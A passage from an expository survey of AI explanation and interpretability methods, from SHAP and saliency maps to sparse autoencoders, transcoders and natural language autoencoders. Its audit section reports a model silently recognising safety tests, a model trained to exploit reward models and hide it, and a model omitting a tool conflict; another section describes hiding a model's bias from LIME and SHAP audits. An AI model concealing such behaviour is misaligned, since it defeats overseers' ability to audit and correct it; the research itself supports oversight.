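Lundberg and Lee show that among all methods that add up scores in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores add up to the model's output. A missing input gets a score of zero. If we change the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. LIME with its usual settings can lack the first property. For example, when w is 1, its surrogate's output for the approved applicant is 3/4, but the model's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and they call this version Kernel SHAP.

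Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every input variable, and thirty variables already give more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so in practice most people use approximations. Exact values are easier to compute for some kinds of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, a variable's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A later method, Tree SHAP, computes exact values efficiently for models made of trees.

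The three properties leave open how to treat variables that we haven't revealed yet. Suppose income and credit history always agree, half of all applicants are good on both, and the model uses only income. Once we learn that an applicant's credit is good, we know that their income is good too, so credit history gets 1/4, the same as income, even though the model doesn't use it. We could instead treat the two as independent, as many implementations do to save computation. Credit history then correctly gets zero, but the method has to run the model on applicants with good income and bad credit, who don't exist, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

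### Correct scores that fit several rules

Even a correct attribution may not determine the scoring rule. Two other rules could score the same four applicants. The additive rule is −1/2 + 3/4 × income + 3/4 × credit, and the lenient rule gives a high score to anyone with at least one good input.

| Income | Credit history | Loan rule | Additive rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
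| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 |

All three rules have an average output of 1/4 and treat the two inputs alike, so for the applicant in the top row, income and credit history each get a score of 3/8 under every rule. If the lender approves outputs above 1/2, the additive rule makes the same decisions as the loan rule, but the lenient rule approves three applicants out of four. The applicant in the top row therefore can't tell from her two scores whether she would still get the loan if her credit worsened. She would be rejected under the loan rule but approved under the lenient one.

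Attributions for several applicants would help show which rule the model uses. For an applicant with good income and bad credit, income gets +1/8 under the loan rule and +3/8 under the additive one. But people often see only the explanation for the decision about them.

### Gradients and saliency maps

If a model is a neural network and we can see inside it, we can calculate how fast its output changes as each input changes. This rate is the gradient, ∂f/∂x. For an image it gives one number per pixel, and a picture of these numbers is called a saliency map. Researchers have proposed many variants:

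- Gradient × input multiplies each rate by the value of the input.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled in each input.
- Guided BackProp sets negative values to zero while it passes the gradient back through the network's units, which gives cleaner pictures.
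- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns.

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and it differs between the two small loan networks from the first section. In the one-unit network, which computes income + credit − 1, the gradient for an approved applicant is 1 for each input. In the two-unit network, it is 0 for income and 1 for credit history, because unit A cancels the effect of unit B when income changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, starting from an applicant with both inputs at 0, assigns 1/2 to each input in the first network, and 0 to income and 1 to credit history in the second.

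Both results are correct. The networks agree on all four applicants but differ on values in between, such as an income of 0.9, and gradients depend on those values. In-between values make sense for the brightness of a pixel but little sense for a yes/no variable. The gradient can also be zero even when an input matters. For an applicant with bad income and bad credit, the one-unit network is switched off, so a tiny improvement in either input has no effect. Integrated Gradients was developed partly to address this problem.

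### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

For several years researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye. A map looked convincing if, for example, it highlighted the bird in a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not rely on visual judgment.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others as trained. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could not do better than chance on new images,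 so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided BackProp and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. An engineer who used such a map to debug a network could be looking at outlines in the photograph rather than at anything the network had learned.

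With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores had become scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through regardless of what the network does. A person who looks only at the resulting picture would miss the change in signs.

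Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images may have caused some of these failures. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to it and a random one may too, in which case we can't judge the method from the similarity of their maps. So they designed tasks where the correct explanation was known and differed from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they pasted two photographs together, say an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided BackProp correctly highlighted the espresso, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

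On these tasks Guided BackProp did as well as the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the randomisation test can rank methods, since both methods pass it when the task is suitable. This seems right, and it limits what passing the test can prove. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image model designed to be interpretable and found that its maps did change when the weights were random. The maps are therefore not just detecting edges in the image, but they could still misrepresent what the weights do.

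### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods contradict each other. They worried when methods picked different top variables, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a loan refusal for which bankruptcy counted in favour of the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. Almost none of them worried about differences in the raw numbers, which they considered incomparable.

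The researchers turned these complaints into six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of the top k variables that two methods have in common. Stricter ones also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of images.

On the COMPAS data, which have seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 variables, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single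 pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return a variable's weight, which measures how sensitive the output is to that variable. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients (with a baseline of zero) both return the weight times the variable's value, which measures how much the variable added to the output. For example, a person's age can add a lot to a score even if one more year would barely change it.

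However, people who use the methods do not seem to choose between them on such grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more, but agreement alone does not make the methods right.

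### What attributions cannot settle

The loan example had one correct attribution and three possible rules. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers every method with two properties, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline set of cases.
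- A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, a variable's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a person wants to know how a model's output would change if one variable moved a little, such as whether raising their income would help or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The person sees the scores and has to choose between two answers.

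The theorem needs two assumptions. The variable must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some baseline cases must lie outside that neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do. Under these assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

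for any test that uses only the scores. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of not reporting one that doesn't, each for the least favourable model. A coin flip achieves 1/2 on both, which is exactly on the limit. The person can't be sure of doing better than that.

The case of a single input variable shows why. Completeness requires the variable's score to equal the model's output minus its average output. If two models behave identically near an applicant's income, and we change one of them only for incomes far from it, that model's average output shifts, and so does the applicant's score. By adjusting the distant part, we can pair any local behaviour with any score. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the variable raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the variable has no effect. Even in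 a linear model, an applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this kind of mistake from a study of cancer trials. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

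The theorem concerns the worst case, which training may rarely produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the scores can fail on simple functions and trained networks. They prove that for a very simple family of curves, ax^n − x with a random a, the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For a sample of cases, they changed one variable at a time and compared the network's actual behavior with what they would infer from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The simpler local methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) did much better on some tables but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

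The image results are less damaging than they sound, because the experiment tested single pixels and people who look at a saliency map usually care about regions. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss, because a refused applicant wants to know which way to change a variable.

Some methods still work despite the theorem. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In a linear model, dividing a variable's SHAP score by the variable's distance from its average gives its weight, unless that distance is zero. Anyone who can run the model can also try a change directly. Suppose the model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and we want to detect whether a 5% change in one variable can move the output by more than 1%. By the formula in the paper, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of 92% and never produce a false positive. However, the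 number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a group of ten takes about 20,000. For a single applicant with a definite question, direct trials often take less computation and are more trustworthy than an attribution.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that a ranking of variables by importance can't always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and savings are so closely correlated that a model can use either. The Rashomon set then contains one good model that relies mostly on income and another that relies mostly on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the order of the two variables undecided. Better estimates of the scores would not solve this, because the three requirements themselves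 conflict. The core proof takes four lines, and the work includes a version verified by Lean, a computer program that checks proofs.

### Models that hide their bias

The failures so far can happen without any intent to deceive, but a company can also deliberately hide a model's bias to pass an audit. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed on COMPAS and other real datasets that a model can keep making biased decisions about real people while neither method's explanations reveal the bias. An auditor who can only query a model therefore shouldn't treat a clean LIME or SHAP report as proof that the model is fair.

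Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). People in applied fields see this weakness as a reason to prefer readable models. Laub and colleagues, for example, mention it alongside Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes in arguing for additive networks in insurance.

### What the methods do well

The best evidence for these methods comes from cases where a model relies on something it obviously shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header and appears in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. On a new set of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

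They then trained a second classifier after removing many such words. It did worse on the original test, at 89%, but better on the web pages, at 69%. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong one. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. When shown explanations from both classifiers, most picked the better one. In another experiment, similar recruits deleted words that looked irrelevant in the explanations. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifier did much better on the web pages.

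In the best-known test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using images in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME highlight the background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that explanations help people notice a planted fault. It had no sound classifier for comparison, so it doesn't show how often explanations would lead people to suspect a fault that isn't there.

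Ribeiro and colleagues also checked LIME against models whose workings they knew. They trained small trees and linear models that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered.

These successes are compatible with the impossibility theorem. LIME removes words and measures the effect, which suited the people in the experiments because they wanted to know which words the classifier depended on. The same kind of score can mislead when someone uses it to answer another question, such as which way to change a variable. Shapley values are also a correct way to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the input variables. An insurer that has to itemise a premium may want this breakdown, but a customer who wants a lower premium needs to know which changes would reduce it.

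### Repairs

Several of the weaknesses have at least partial repairs. Tree SHAP avoids some of the crude approximations that Kernel SHAP needs. Users can check how well a LIME surrogate fits before they trust it, and rerun LIME to see whether the scores change. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends DASH, which uses an ensemble of models to get a stable ranking. DASH suits an analyst who wants to know which variables are informative in general, but is less useful to someone refused by one particular model.

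Graying out a patch or deleting a word may give the model an input unlike anything in its training, and the model may then react more to the unfamiliar input than to the loss of that part. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this by training a language model with many words masked, so that it learns to recognize missing information. They argue that attributions for ordinary models often measure only sensitivity to small changes, not the effect of a change that a person would care about. Their method has to be applied during training, so it can't help explain a finished model.

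Researchers explaining finished models increasingly study the parts inside the network rather than the inputs. They intervene on those parts directly or use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features. But each intervention shows the effect of only one small part, and Gao and colleagues point out that it is hard to combine many such effects into an account of how the whole model behaves.

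## How well can researchers read the inside of a trained language model?

Researchers can record every activation in a language model and change any of them to see what happens. The hard part is deciding which pieces to treat as the units of an explanation, because a single neuron, the obvious candidate, often seems to respond to several unrelated things.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the result. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

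A circuit is the small set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits partly by ablation, which means switching off a part or fixing it at its average value. In the two-unit loan network from the first section, unit A averages 3/4 over the four applicants. If we fix it there, the output is 5/4 for everyone with good income and −3/4 for everyone else. The output no longer depends on credit history, so credit history must act through A, though we still have no name for what A measures.

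To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score this as

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

Here m measures the behaviour, for example as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents", and m(nothing) is the value of m with every part ablated. If m is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit running, the score is 0.9. For a second measure, completeness, researchers ablate the circuit itself and check that the behaviour disappears. Neither measure tests whether the names people give to the circuit's parts are right, so people can still misunderstand a circuit that does well on both.

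### Superposition

In one well-known image model, a neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For several years the leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Superposition can work because most features are absent from most inputs.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for newcomers, illustrates the idea with two neurons that hold five concepts. Each concept corresponds to a corner of a regular pentagon, and that corner's two coordinates are the activations of the two neurons.

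| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A is positive for features 1, 2 and 5, so it has no single meaning. A later layer can still detect a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, the sum is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A cut-off just above 0.31 leaves only feature 1.

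The later layer makes a mistake when features 1 and 3 occur together. The activations are then 0.19 and 0.59, which gives 0.62 for feature 2 and only 0.19 for each of features 1 and 3. The layer therefore detects feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two features that are present. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, mistakes like this happen about once in 2,000 inputs. That error rate may be acceptable in exchange for storing three extra features.

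### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector x from the language model, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The function g sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and together the columns form a dictionary of features. Training minimises

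‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a regularisation penalty that favours explaining each activation with a few features. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. After training, a person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

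With enough examples, an SAE could recover all five rows of the pentagon table. It would still misread the case where features 1 and 3 occur together, because the activations 0.19 and 0.59 also equal 0.62 times feature 2. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for features 1 and 3 and only 0.62λ for feature 2, so the wrong description has the lower training loss. The penalty builds in an assumption that few features are active at once, and reconstruction error can be low even when that assumption fails.

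Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the part they miss, called the error term, has no label. Arora and colleagues mention two more problems with learned features. One concept can split into several narrow features, and a general feature can stop firing on cases that a more specific feature has absorbed.

A list of features can also hide how the features relate to each other. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes networks that represent the days of the week as directions in a single plane, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. Listing seven separate day features would leave out this arrangement, which the network may use to count days.

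### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model but not how the model computes them. A transcoder describes more of the computation, because it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a sparse set of features. Each feature reads one direction and writes another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer.

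Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with transcoders to get a replacement model with parts that people can label. For a single prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens, so they can draw an attribution graph, with active features as nodes and contributions as arrows. They remove the weakest arrows and group related features. Lindsey and colleagues drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

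The graph describes how the replacement model processes one prompt. Extra nodes represent what the transcoders did not reproduce. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are frozen.

A replacement model that gives the right outputs may still use different steps from the real model. For example, an early layer of the real model might turn "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later layer might turn "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could use one feature for each step. But since its features can write to later layers, a single "Dallas" feature could write both "Texas" and "Austin" directly. Using one active feature instead of two can reduce the penalty. The dictionary would need a separate feature like this for Houston and every other city, but the penalty depends on the number of active features, not the size of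 the dictionary.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions, where the true circuit is known. The transcoders represented circuits with several steps as sums of single steps, and commonly used sparsity penalties could encourage this. In preliminary evidence from real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour, so at least one must have been misleading.

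An experiment on the original model can often settle such a conflict. If we replace the "Texas" activations with those for California and the answer changes to Sacramento, the model uses the middle step. If it took the shortcut, the answer would not change. Attribution graphs are therefore most useful for deciding which experiments to run.

### Interference weights

People who want to read a network like a computer program need a description that holds for every prompt. The weights could provide one because they stay the same for every input, but superposition complicates them too. Features in different layers interact through the residual stream. An earlier feature writes in one direction, a later feature reads in another, and the dot product of the two directions gives the strength of the connection, called a virtual weight. If there are more features than the stream has dimensions, some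 unrelated features will have nonzero connections. In the pentagon, for example, a unit that reads feature 2 picks up 0.31 whenever feature 1 is present, whether or not that is useful.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions. They trained a transcoder on the MLP and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

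The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the outputs raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight, meaning one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. This example is especially convincing because it involves only tokens, whose meaning nobody disputes, and doesn't depend on the transcoder.

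Since a weight's size alone can't identify interference, researchers also measured its effectiveness, which is how much the output probabilities would change without it, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss would rise without it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", because other paths almost always outweighed it. Sorting by effectiveness moved sensible upper-case continuations to the top, including the "E" that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. Sorting wasn't always necessary, since a feature for Chinese text already had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

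When the researchers removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but the remaining 15% still amounts to some 50 million virtual weights, about 17 times the model's number of parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better filter won't be enough and that researchers need a better choice of units. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by training networks whose weights are almost all zero.

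### Turning activations into text

Someone still has to label the features of an SAE and trace the arrows of an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that produces text directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes an explanation z of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only that text and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

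‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. If the text omits something important about the activation, the reconstruction tends to suffer.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is made of discrete words and gradients can't pass through them. It writes several explanations of the same activation. Explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error get a higher reward, and training makes them more likely.

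This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the explanations turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The first stage explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the second raised this to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code in the wording, they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

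Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For a prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before that word appeared, well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

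In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised a safety test without saying so. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Noqta, a secondary source, gives rates of about 16% on destructive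 coding tasks, 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations with users.

Researchers can't check these rates directly, because there is no independent record of what the model had recognised. But the rates did respond to experiments as expected. More realistic prompts lowered them or left them unchanged, and pushing the activations toward a known "this is a test" direction raised them. The rates are useful for comparisons but don't measure how often the model recognises a test. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because 50 tokens from a long response usually missed the relevant passage.

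For a more demanding test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. An AI agent had to find the root of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded even without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. According to Noqta, the success rate was 12–15% with an NLA and under 3% for the baselines, so even agents with an NLA failed in at least 85% of attempts. Success also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual biases but never reward models.

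The main weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. Given a passage about Korean history, an NLA may name a king or a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could only check claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's own processing, which auditors care about.

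A low reconstruction error shows that an explanation carries information about an activation, but not that the model uses this information or that the verbalizer added no conclusions of its own. Editing the explanation is a better test. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

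NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical when the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Going back to neurons

SAEs, transcoders and NLAs all place a second trained model between the reader and the network, and each adds its own errors. Researchers have justified this by saying that the neurons themselves are too tangled to use. Arora and colleagues tested that claim on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and found that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons in two ways.

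First, researchers changed where they measured. In an MLP, each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, and then a matrix mixes the outputs of all the neurons before the result is added to the residual stream. Earlier work had compared SAE features with these mixed outputs. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before mixing, and the circuits they needed were about 100 times smaller.

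Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose neurons for a circuit. Earlier work ranked neurons by Integrated Gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. They used RelP, which multiplies a neuron's activation by a modified gradient, computed by treating each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier. RelP needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for their version of Integrated Gradients.

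The test was subject-verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of SAE features. Neurons had therefore seemed more opaque than they are because of how people measured them. The result covers only a simple grammatical task and existing SAEs, so it doesn't prove that neurons would match the best possible dictionary on every task.

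They then repeated the Dallas experiment using neurons alone. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", much like those Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

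These interventions act on the model's own parts, so researchers don't have to ask whether a replacement model matches the original. The resulting circuits are still hard to read. A person chose those 23 neurons out of 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily. Circuits that also trace the connections between neurons are even harder to read. In the grammar task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

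### Are neural networks "already clean"?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much broader claim about neurons. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is the neuron for cats and cars. When he looked at the old images again, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle share a V shape. The neuron also fires for the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision later that month clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

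Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

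He also blames the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, were easy to interpret. He reports that later improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%, with no change in size or training data.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Neurons in many recent models can fire positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an older model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, but he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

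The commentary *I Can See Everything* points out that the old and new percentages aren't directly comparable. The tools have improved, but the standard for counting a neuron as understood has also changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still have unrelated meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember the work as a major moment in the history of science.

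The dispute over standards is hard to settle with examples, because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any list. A stricter test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use this test as part of evaluating their descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They also compare neurons with random directions in the network, and conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

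Researchers can also study what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the Gospel writer John and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, which explains why it fires for two seemingly unrelated things. In their samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

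This work makes a fairly good case that people gave up on neurons too early, but it doesn't show that a network made of readable neurons is itself readable. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that communicate through a stream of only 1,600 numbers per token, so many unrelated neurons must have nonzero connections, whatever each neuron means on its own. The "utions" weight connects two tokens, which are as readable as units can be.

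Nanda raises a related objection that matters more for safety. He thinks it will be hard to guarantee that an explanation of a neuron is complete, since a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with another neuron, even one for socks. Cammarata expects this to get easier as researchers explain more of the network, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He also offers a further idea, which he labels "highly speculative", that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs. According to Hindustan Times, it is too early to tell whether his approach will scale to the millions of neurons in frontier models.

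## Do people understand simple models better than explained ones?

Both routes assume that people who read a simple model, or an explanation of a complex one, will understand the model. Researchers can test this only by giving people models and explanations and observing what they do.

Researchers have looked at whether people can predict a model's output, know when to rely on it, and notice its mistakes. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone can know a lender's formula by heart and still not notice an extra zero in an applicant's income.

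### Predicting what a model will do

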